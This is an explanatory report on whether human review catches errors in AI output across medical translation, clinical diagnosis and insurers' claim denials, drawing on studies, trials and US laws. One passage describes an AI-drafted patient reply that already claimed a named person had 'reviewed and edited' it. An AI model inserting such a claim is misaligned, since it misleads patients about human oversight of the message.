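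The six reviewers caught some types of error more often than others. All six removed an addition that was not in the original. Four corrected a wrong number, and three restored a negation whose loss had turned "no significant differences" into "significant differences". Only one noticed that two numbers had swapped places. All six missed the same three of the four wrong acronyms. A hospital would want a reviewer to find wrong numbers, lost negations and garbled abbreviations in a discharge sheet.

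Highlights raised the share corrected to between 60% and 63%. One highlighting method marked every seeded error, but translators using it corrected only 60%, so inattention was not the only reason errors remained. The highlights also marked a lot of correct text. Translators called them distracting, and most thought the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Each group had only six people, so the comparison between groups is rough.

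Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but Sarti and colleagues also had annotators count the errors in a sample of the texts before and after editing. When editors worked without highlights, major errors fell from 55 to 19 in Italian (65%) and from 39 to 24 in Dutch (38%). Minor errors fell by only about a fifth in both languages. These are net reductions, so they account for new mistakes the editors introduced. For example, the edited Dutch texts had an average of five minor inconsistencies of style that were not in the machine output.

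The study's conditions differed from a hospital's. The researchers picked texts that were hard for the machine, and the editing program lacked the glossaries and spellcheckers that translators normally use. One result is relevant to the Somali puzzle. Faster translators did not produce noticeably worse texts, so a short editing time is weak evidence of careless editing.

Reviewers can also introduce errors into text that was right. In a small classroom study, *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 translation students spent 45 minutes post-editing ChatGPT's Spanish version of a short German news item about inflation. The researchers identified 67 machine errors across the students' drafts. The students corrected 37, left 23 alone and replaced 7 with different errors. They also made 28 correct passages wrong. The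 finished texts therefore contained 58 recorded errors, only nine fewer than the drafts.

The students made another 37 changes that replaced one acceptable wording with another. Only about a third of their 109 recorded changes fixed anything, so a supervisor who judged the review by its override rate would have greatly overestimated how much it corrected. The students were most likely to leave errors of tense and meaning, because the text still read fluently with them in it.

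The students were still learning German, and a qualified medical translator should spoil far fewer correct passages. All the recorded changes and errors came from 12 of the 20 students, and the researchers could not tell whether the other eight had edited well or had hardly engaged. The researchers also did not count the total number of correct passages, so the study gives no spoiling rate to use in a formula.

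People also make mistakes when they translate from scratch. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) found that trainees who post-edited averaged 6.4 accuracy errors, while those who translated unaided averaged 8.3. That difference is borderline and could be due to chance, but the post-editors also made fewer than half as many fluency errors. An occasional spoiled sentence is therefore a reason to ask what each round of editing achieves, but not to give up machine drafts.

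Translators apparently do not become careful enough to make up for a worse machine draft. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a comparison of several translation systems on specialised text, reports that translators tended to produce worse edited texts when the system's draft was worse. Subject experts, here specialists in natural language processing, scored higher than the translators on average, and the weakest system's poor drafts did not seem to make their edited texts worse. Knowledge of the subject may help a reviewer see that a fluent sentence cannot be right.

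### When the reviewers are doctors

Radiology reports are a good place to look for that effect because they are full of abbreviations and specialist terms. In January 2026, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues translated 310 German reports into English with DeepL, a commercial translation service (*Fluent but not fail-safe*, 2026). Eight radiologists compared the translations with the originals, scored them and corrected whatever they thought was wrong.

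They rated 65% of the translations good or excellent and 11% poor or unusable. Some of the errors were serious. DeepL translated *Mehrsklerosierung*, a term for increased hardening of tissue such as bone, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. It also moved a finding from one joint to another. Both errors were in fluent English, so an English-speaking doctor who received either report would have had no reason to doubt the wording.

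All eight radiologists read the same 30 reports, and their scores hardly agreed. At least one radiologist rated the translation poor or unusable in 18 of the reports, but a second agreed in only 8 of those. If a hospital asked one reviewer whether a translation was good enough to send, the answer would depend heavily on who was reviewing. Seibold and colleagues found much closer agreement in the corrected texts and conclude that corrections are a better guide than scores. That is plausible, but the corrected texts were bound to resemble each other because every radiologist started from the same draft and presumably left most of it unchanged.

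The researchers also tried to predict automatically which reports needed human review, which would let hospitals focus reviewers' time on those reports. No method did reliably better than chance at finding the 18 reports with at least one bad rating. Two language models did moderately well at finding the 8 reports that met a stricter standard for needing review. Another program, trained on the radiologists' corrections, identified with moderate success the passages that most of the radiologists changed. None of these methods is yet good enough to decide which reports can go without review.

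The study doesn't show how many errors the radiologists missed, because nobody checked their corrections against an independent standard. The radiologists were editing into a second language, and six of the eight were still in training. Knowing medicine would not by itself make them qualified translators under Section 1557.

### Newer models and neglected languages

By 2024, language models could translate into Spanish nearly as well as professionals. Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, compared GPT-4o with professional translators on 20 sets of pediatric patient instructions. Their scores differed by 1.6 points on a 100-point quality scale, within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. Professional translators who rated both versions preferred GPT-4o's 52% of the time.

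Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 randomly chosen discharge sheets. Two doctors and two medical interpreters checked the translations for anything unfit for clinical use. They flagged one, which translated "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, but then accepted it because that is a normal Spanish term.

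Finding no unacceptable translations in 100 is impressive, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a hospital that issues 10,000 Spanish sheets a year would hand out 300 bad ones. The two studies also share authors with each other and with the six-language experiment by Brewster and colleagues. All the Spanish in the two studies came from carefully worded prompts or controlled systems, so a nurse using a phone may get worse results.

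The evidence is patchier for languages other than Spanish. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translated four short texts into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Hospital translators found potentially harmful errors in the Albanian and Portuguese translations from Copilot and Google, but none in those from ChatGPT-4. They found no harmful errors in any of the Vietnamese translations.

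That last result is surprising given that 41% of Vietnamese sections in Seattle had impactful errors. Newer technology can't fully explain the difference, because Google Translate did as well as ChatGPT-4. The texts were shorter, the researchers had written them for the study, and one translator judged all the Vietnamese translations. Error rates from different studies evidently depend on the texts and the scorer as much as on the machine, and four texts are too few to overturn the Seattle figure.

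Automatic scoring avoids the problem of strict or lenient judges, but it penalises correct paraphrases and doesn't measure harm. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, used it to measure how closely machine translations of two invented medical summaries matched a professional translation in Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. In Chinese, the match was much poorer for a technical letter than for a plain summary. The study is more useful for the translation company's admission that it had drafted the "professional" Arabic version with AI tools and then had a translator review it. Where this is normal practice, studies that compare machine and professional translation are partly comparing unreviewed and reviewed machine translation.

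The evidence is older than its publication dates suggest. The emergency department study published in April 2026 used the public tools of September 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024. None of these studies tests a 2026 language model in Somali, Armenian or Albanian. The newest system in any of the clinical evaluations is DeepL as of January 2026, translating from German into English, two languages with very large amounts of training text.

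The older figures still roughly apply to a hospital that runs the same kind of tool as Seattle's. For the best current models, the 92% error rate in Somali is very probably too high, and nobody should quote it as the present error rate of "AI translation". The gap between languages has better support, because Azure's translator and GPT-4o, two quite different technologies, both did badly in Somali and well in Spanish. The amount of text that exists in a language doesn't fully explain the gap. Bengali is usually counted among the poorly served languages, yet GPT-4o's Bengali translations scored about as well as the professionals'. Each language therefore needs its own test, repeated when the model changes.

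### Break-even by language

Applying the formula for residual error to the Seattle error rates requires a catch rate and a spoiling rate. Neither has been measured for medical translators in these four languages, so the values used here are assumptions. The catch rate is either 44%, the share of seeded errors that translators corrected unaided in the *QE4PE* experiment, or 65%, the net reduction in major errors in the experiment's Italian texts. The spoiling rate is 2%, as in the invented hospital example.

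| Language | Machine error (measured) | Residual error if reviewers catch 44% | Residual error if they catch 65% | Professional translation (measured) | Catch rate needed to match professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 6% | 4% | 7% | 27% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 24% | 16% | 14% | 69% |
| Chinese | 52% | 30% | 19% | 20% | 63% |
| Somali | 92% | 52% | 32% | 13% | 86% |

In Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali, review is worthwhile under almost any assumption. A reviewer who catches 44% of errors in Chinese would have to spoil nearly half of the correct sections before review did more harm than good. In Somali, only 8% of sections were correct to begin with, so review would remove more errors than it added even if the reviewer spoiled every correct section.

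Although review is worth having, a Somali family's sheet that had been through the weaker kind would still contain a clinically important error in about half its sections, four times as many as in a professional translation. The hospital would have complied with the rule on reviewing, but it would have done better to translate the sheet from scratch. To match the professionals, the reviewer would need to catch 86% of the errors, about twice the rate in the experiment.

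The Somali row may overstate how many sections still contain important errors after review. The Boston evaluators rated edited Somali translations level with professional ones on meaning and risk of harm, which would be surprising if half the edited sections still contained important errors. GPT-4o may have made fewer mistakes than Azure's tool did. Reviewers may also catch more errors when the draft is so bad that they rewrite whole sentences. On the other hand, when a section contains several errors, the catch rate per error overstates the catch rate per section, because the reviewer has to fix them all.

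Whether review reduces errors is least clear for Spanish. With a machine error rate of 7% and a catch rate of 44%, it does if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 3.3% of correct sections. If a newer model gets only 3% of texts wrong, the highest rate compatible with the 100 emergency department sheets, the limit drops to about 1.4%. At 1% wrong, the limit is about one correct text in 225, and a careful professional might well stay under that. The Boston results are mildly encouraging, since evaluators scored edited Spanish above professional Spanish and gave no sign that the editors had damaged GPT-4o's good drafts. However, one spoiled text in 225 would hardly change an average score. Settling the matter would require giving Spanish reviewers several hundred translations already known to be correct and counting how many they spoil.

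## Do clinicians catch the mistakes of AI they are required to check?

Clinicians who review AI output, such as a suggested diagnosis, a note for the medical record or a reply to a patient's question, usually have to judge its substance. Three American rules rely on that judgement, but only the one in Texas requires a clinician to make it.

### What the rules require

California's Assembly Bill 3030 covers messages about a patient's health that a hospital, clinic or doctor's office produces with generative AI. These messages must include a disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for contacting a person, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" them, according to the text in the online archive AGORA (*California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according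 to the National Law Review, and Counsel Stack's copy (*California § 1339.75*, 2024) listed no amendments as of May 2026.

A clinic may therefore send AI replies that nobody has read, provided it labels them. Reviewed replies need no label, much as an organisation in Québec avoids other duties by involving a person. California's law doesn't define a review, require a record of one or set a standard of accuracy. A doctor who skims a draft and presses "send" has arguably complied, and the patient is unlikely to complain because nothing shows that AI wrote the message. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) reported that the state's two medical boards expected to set up a complaints process but had announced no date.

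The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations only if they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Unlike in California, they must tell patients that they use AI even if they review its output. The state can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a deliberate one, and $250,000 if someone deliberately used patients' health information for financial gain. A regulator can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations.

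The original Texas bill made the law's purpose clearer. It required practitioners to review AI output "to ensure the accuracy" of the information, and it covered AI used for diagnostic "or other purposes". The enacted text drops both phrases, so a program that only transcribes what doctor and patient say may fall outside the review duty, although the reference to "all records" could be read to include it.

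Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support the professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version three weeks old. It is final but not legally binding.

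In effect, the FDA relies on the possibility of a human check instead of checking the product itself. Developers should explain in plain language what data the program uses, how they validated it and what is missing from the patient's record. The FDA excludes programs for urgent decisions from this exemption because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the advice. For example, it does not intend to regulate certain programs that estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it still oversees one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA says in its guidance that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the advice, but it does not specify what share of wrong recommendations users must catch.

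### When the AI is wrong

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated the kind of review that AB 3030 rewards. Twenty primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

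At that rate, if Californian doctors reviewed 100 flawed drafts, about 67 would reach patients with the error and without a disclaimer. A disclaimer might not have made those patients more careful. The simulation was small, and doctors may take less care with invented patients than with their own. On the other hand, the doctors in the simulation were not working through a full inbox at the end of a clinic.

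Training in AI does not fully protect doctors from its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. Half the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

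Doctors who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Doctors who received flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first when the advice was unaltered, they reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of cases with flawed advice. That is much better than in the message simulation, but about 29 percentage points lower than with unaltered advice.

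Half is a very high error rate. If the AI had been wrong in one case in ten and each mistake had done the same damage, the doctors' average accuracy would have fallen by only about three points. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) describes a different trial by Qazi's team, in which doctors scored 71.4% with a language model after AI training and 42.6% without one.

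The best-known mammography experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews, is older and found larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists might have made some of those mistakes without any suggestion, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

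Another frequently cited figure comes from Wang and colleagues (2023), who had 40 clinicians look for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans with and without AI. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, they attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help to automation bias. That is a share of the errors that remained, not of the AI's wrong outputs. Suppose clinicians make 100 errors unaided and 60 with AI, of which 27 come from trusting it too much. Automation bias then accounts for 45% of the errors made with AI, but patients are still better off because clinicians make 40 fewer errors.

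Few experiments use the mistakes an AI makes by itself. An exception is Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, who gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats, with its errors left in:

| Format of the AI's answer | AI's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong AI diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
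|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first item | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% for the first item |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The figures vary within each range depending on whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Each percentage in the last column is based on only four to seven wrong AI diagnoses, though many radiologists saw each one. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without the AI, and those who rejected a wrong diagnosis may have replaced it with another wrong one.

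The FDA's test assumes that professionals who can see the basis of a recommendation will judge it for themselves. The success of step-by-step reasoning in the experiment supports that assumption, but a faulty explanation did not make radiologists more suspicious. With the ranked list, they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 80% of the time when the explanation was also wrong and 63% when it was right. The opposite pattern would be more likely if they had been checking the reasoning. The benefit of the step-by-step format was also no longer statistically significant when Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only cases in which all three formats were right or all were wrong, though this excluded many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

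The ranked list also did badly, even though the FDA guidance gives prioritised lists as an example of acceptable support. Programs that interpret scans remain medical devices whatever format they use, so the experiment doesn't test software that the FDA exempts. But it does suggest that doctors may not consider alternatives even when the software lists them.

Doctors in ordinary practice have sometimes done better. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, which implies they caught about 75% of the mistakes. In 10% of cases the mistake led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners.

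### When clinicians work well with AI

The strongest evidence for combining clinicians and AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

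Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. That is roughly 75 more cancers in an AI group of about 53,000 women. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Extra detections could be misleading if they were mostly harmless cancers and dangerous ones were still missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI group did no worse by the trial's standard. The AI-supported programme detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% under standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

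MASAI is better evidence than the Dratsch experiment on whether AI makes radiologists worse at their job, and its results are reassuring. It measured the net effect of real software in ordinary screening, while the AI in the Dratsch experiment was wrong by design for 30% of the test images. But MASAI does not show that radiologists are good at catching the AI's mistakes. It did not separate the AI errors they corrected from those they accepted, and the improvement could come mostly from cancers that the software pointed out.

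The Swedish trial is also an awkward precedent for review mandates, because the screening programme improved while using less human review. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test removing people altogether. The programme used the software's risk score to choose which mammograms got a second reading. The automatic methods described earlier for choosing which translated radiology reports need review were not good enough to direct human review in this way.

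Colonoscopy is another success. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which software marked possible growths on the live video. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor can inspect a marked spot at once through the same camera, so a false alarm is relatively easy to dismiss. A warning missing from an AI-written message is harder to notice, because the doctor has to open the patient's record and work out what the message should have contained.

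Doctors also seem able to keep their own judgement when AI collects information for them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. If doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed systematically from those of doctors without it. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the doctors spotted any particular mistake.

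### When the AI does better alone

Reviewers can also lower accuracy by rejecting advice that is right. In three randomised trials of diagnosis from written cases, the model working alone beat doctors who had its help:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
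| Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave doctors access to GPT-4 and found no significant benefit. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested two more structured ways of combining doctors and AI, and both helped. Sánchez's review of October 2026 describes Goh's trial as the only randomised test of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but the two later trials show that its result does not hold generally.

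Bentegeac and colleagues tested the most recent model of the three, OpenAI's GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. They recruited 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, and counted an answer as correct if the clinician's top three diagnoses included the true one. Clinicians in the AI group answered each case, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answer.

In 178 answers, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. After seeing GPT-5's answer, the clinicians corrected 85 of these, but in the other 93 they rejected the right answer or failed to recognise it. The residual error was about 23% for GPT-5 alone and about 42% when a clinician had the final word. The clinicians did much better with AI than without it, but as reviewers of its answers they added more errors than they removed.

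Bentegeac and colleagues stress a more reassuring result, that only one of the 69 answers that were right at the start became wrong after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion. But those 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 agreed with the clinician. A catch rate should count only cases where GPT-5 was wrong, so the true rate of harm from bad suggestions could be considerably higher than one in 69.

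Clinicians in the AI group were right in 25% of cases before they saw the suggestion, compared with 37% in the group without AI. The difference may be due to chance, or people may put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming.

Radiologists have also been reluctant to use good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but access to it did not improve their performance on average. The researchers concluded that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and called this automation neglect. A law that warns reviewers only about automation bias could make this problem worse.

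None of this shows that hospitals should let AI diagnose patients alone. Written cases contain selected facts about one illness, while a doctor has to find out which facts matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which language models outperformed humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic or the clinicians were experienced. However, GPT-5's successors may have widened the gap on written cases.

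A more realistic simulation from September 2026, in which doctors had to question a simulated patient rather than work from a ready-made summary, also found a benefit from AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in about 75% of consultations with live AI suggestions and 62% without them, after statistical adjustment.

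### Task, expertise and workflow

The results make more sense if a clinician's ability to check a particular output matters more than general vigilance. A colonoscopist can look again at the marked tissue, and a cardiologist can read the heart trace. But a kidney specialist facing an unfamiliar disease may have no quick way to tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and so keeps the original answer.

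Expertise helps clinicians catch AI mistakes, but even experts miss many. In Dratsch's experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to grade the image correctly, but they still graded more than half of these images incorrectly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference by experience or specialty, though their trial was too small to rule one out.

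Doctors' skills may also fade when they use AI routinely. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopists who found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% when they worked without it after using it routinely. Other changes over the same period may explain the drop. If AI use did weaken their skills, a reviewer who was competent when a hospital bought its software may be less so a few years later.

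The order of work also matters, because a radiologist who sees the AI's marks before reading a scan cannot give a fully independent opinion. ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study, avoided this by treating the AI as a third reader whose results the two radiologists did not see. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a case went to a joint discussion if the AI's score exceeded a threshold, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two, but this approach still requires radiologists to read every scan.

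The kidney specialists decided first and then ignored half of the useful corrections, so it may not always be best for clinicians to decide first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. The meta-analysis found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked in sequence. It also found that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Under a typical review mandate, a person checks a draft the machine has already written, which is the sequential arrangement that did worse in that analysis.

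### Has a legal duty changed practice?

All the experiments and trials described here measure how clinicians perform with AI, and none tests the effect of a legal duty to review its output. None compared clinicians who had such a duty with clinicians who did not, or followed the same clinics before and after AB 3030 or SB 1188 took effect. A duty backed by fines might make doctors read more carefully, or it might equally just make them click a button marked "reviewed" more often. The experiments can't show which would happen, because their participants faced no risk of a fine or of losing their licence.

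Records from ordinary practice show that many clinicians edit AI drafts without a specific law requiring it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, including several pilots in working clinics. Clinicians in the pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. This is compatible with the results of Biro's simulation, because a doctor may shorten a draft, add a friendly sentence and still miss a wrong dose.

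A statement that someone reviewed an AI draft can be weak evidence that they did, as an example in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) shows. The AI wrote a 103-word reply about a patient's knee and elbow, and the doctor sent a different one of 59 words. But the AI's draft already ended with a line stating that a named person had "reviewed and edited" the message. If the doctor had sent the draft unchanged, the patient would still have been told this.

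Agreement rates are as ambiguous as low override rates. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that across 102,059 virtual primary care visits, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its top suggestion 60.9% of the time. The clinicians had seen the list before deciding, so these figures don't show whether they reached the same diagnosis independently or deferred to the AI.

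The California and Texas laws would be fairly easy to study, because messaging software can store the AI's draft and the message the doctor sends. Researchers could compare how much doctors edited drafts, and how long they spent on them, before and after January 2025 in California and in a state with no such law. They would still need independent clinicians to check a sample of drafts and final messages against patients' records. A Texas study would compare diagnostic records before and after September 2025.

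## Does a doctor's review change insurers' automated denials?

An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for treatment keeps the money, whereas a hospital gains nothing from a mistranslated dose or a missed tumour. The doctor who has to check the insurer's refusal usually works for the insurer.

American insurers decide whether to pay for care at several points. Under prior authorisation, a doctor's office asks for approval before treating the patient. During a long stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home, the insurer periodically decides whether to keep paying. After treatment, it checks the bill. Software can immediately approve requests that match the insurer's coverage rules. Other requests traditionally go to a nurse and then to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims, as former insurance executives told the news organisation ProPublica.

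The law generally requires a doctor's review only when an insurer denies care on medical grounds. An insurer can approve care or reject a duplicate bill without one. The machine output that the doctor reviews is therefore a proposed denial, which is wrong if the plan should cover the care. The doctor catches the mistake by approving the care.

### What the rules require

Under California law, only a licensed physician or other competent health professional could already deny a request on medical grounds when Senate Bill 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", took effect on 1 January 2025. The bill added rules for software. A program must take account of the patient's own medical history, may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and may not itself deny, delay or change care on medical grounds.

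SB 1120 covers requests made before, during and after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The professional must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. This requirement is more specific than those in Section 1557 or California's law on AI messages. A health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime, according to the California Legislature's (2025) digest of the bill. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on the share of denials that may be wrong.

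At least four other states passed similar laws in 2025. Maryland's follows California's closely, and Nebraska's forbids insurers from denying care based solely on AI. Arizona's, which was the last set to take effect, in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial personally. Texas went furthest, barring automated systems from making adverse decisions even in part.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 1120 stays in force unless Congress or a court overrides it, and neither appears to have done so. Older federal laws limit the state rules more. Under those laws, most state insurance rules don't apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, or to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the government pays to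 cover older people.

Federal regulations require Medicare Advantage plans to have a physician or another professional with suitable expertise review a denial on medical grounds before issuing it. Since 2024, plans have also had to consider the individual patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. CMS later proposed further rules on AI but left them out of its April 2025 final regulation. The rule requiring individual assessment appears to remain in force.

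Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required prior authorisation until CMS launched a pilot called WISeR on 1 January 2026. The pilot operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Technology companies use AI to assess requests for selected procedures. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that a licensed clinician must sign off before a company formally denies a request.

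The companies' pay depends partly on how much spending they prevent. Ensemble's *The WISeR Model* calls this arrangement controversial. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that CMS once paid auditors contingency fees, and that the resulting denials created a large backlog of appeals. Under WISeR, a provider can appeal only after treating the patient and submitting a claim, so the appeal statistics will omit patients who give up on the treatment after a refusal.

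The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided in 2026 that HHS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before announcing it, according to MacEachern. Congress could therefore repeal the pilot, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, though a repeal would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A separate bill introduced in December 2025 would ban the pilot and others like it. EFF, a digital rights group, has sued for records about the companies' systems because little is public about how they work. EFF also doubts that the clinicians' review is a sufficient safeguard, because of automation bias.

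### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

The best-documented case of rubber-stamping by an insurer predates all these AI laws. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system lists the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each test or treatment acceptable. If a bill pairs a test or treatment with any other diagnosis, the system flags it for denial and a medical director signs the denial.

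Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Former employees said that the medical directors saw no patient records.

Many states already required a doctor's review. California's regulations required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a former state insurance commissioner found it hard to imagine that a review lasting a few seconds would satisfy them. Maryland's insurance regulator said that if medical directors were truly rubber-stamping the software's output, they would have difficulty complying with state law. Yet Cigna had used the system for more than a decade. A former official who helped devise it recalled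 thinking it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but said the company's lawyers approved it.

Cigna disputes this account. Its website says that PxDx is simple sorting technology that matches codes and uses no algorithms or AI. Cigna says that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. Patients have already had the treatment when a claim is denied this way, and those who used a provider in Cigna's network should not receive a bill. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* in Becker's Payer Issues, Cigna also says that doctors receive flagged claims in batches of no more than 50 and review each one individually.

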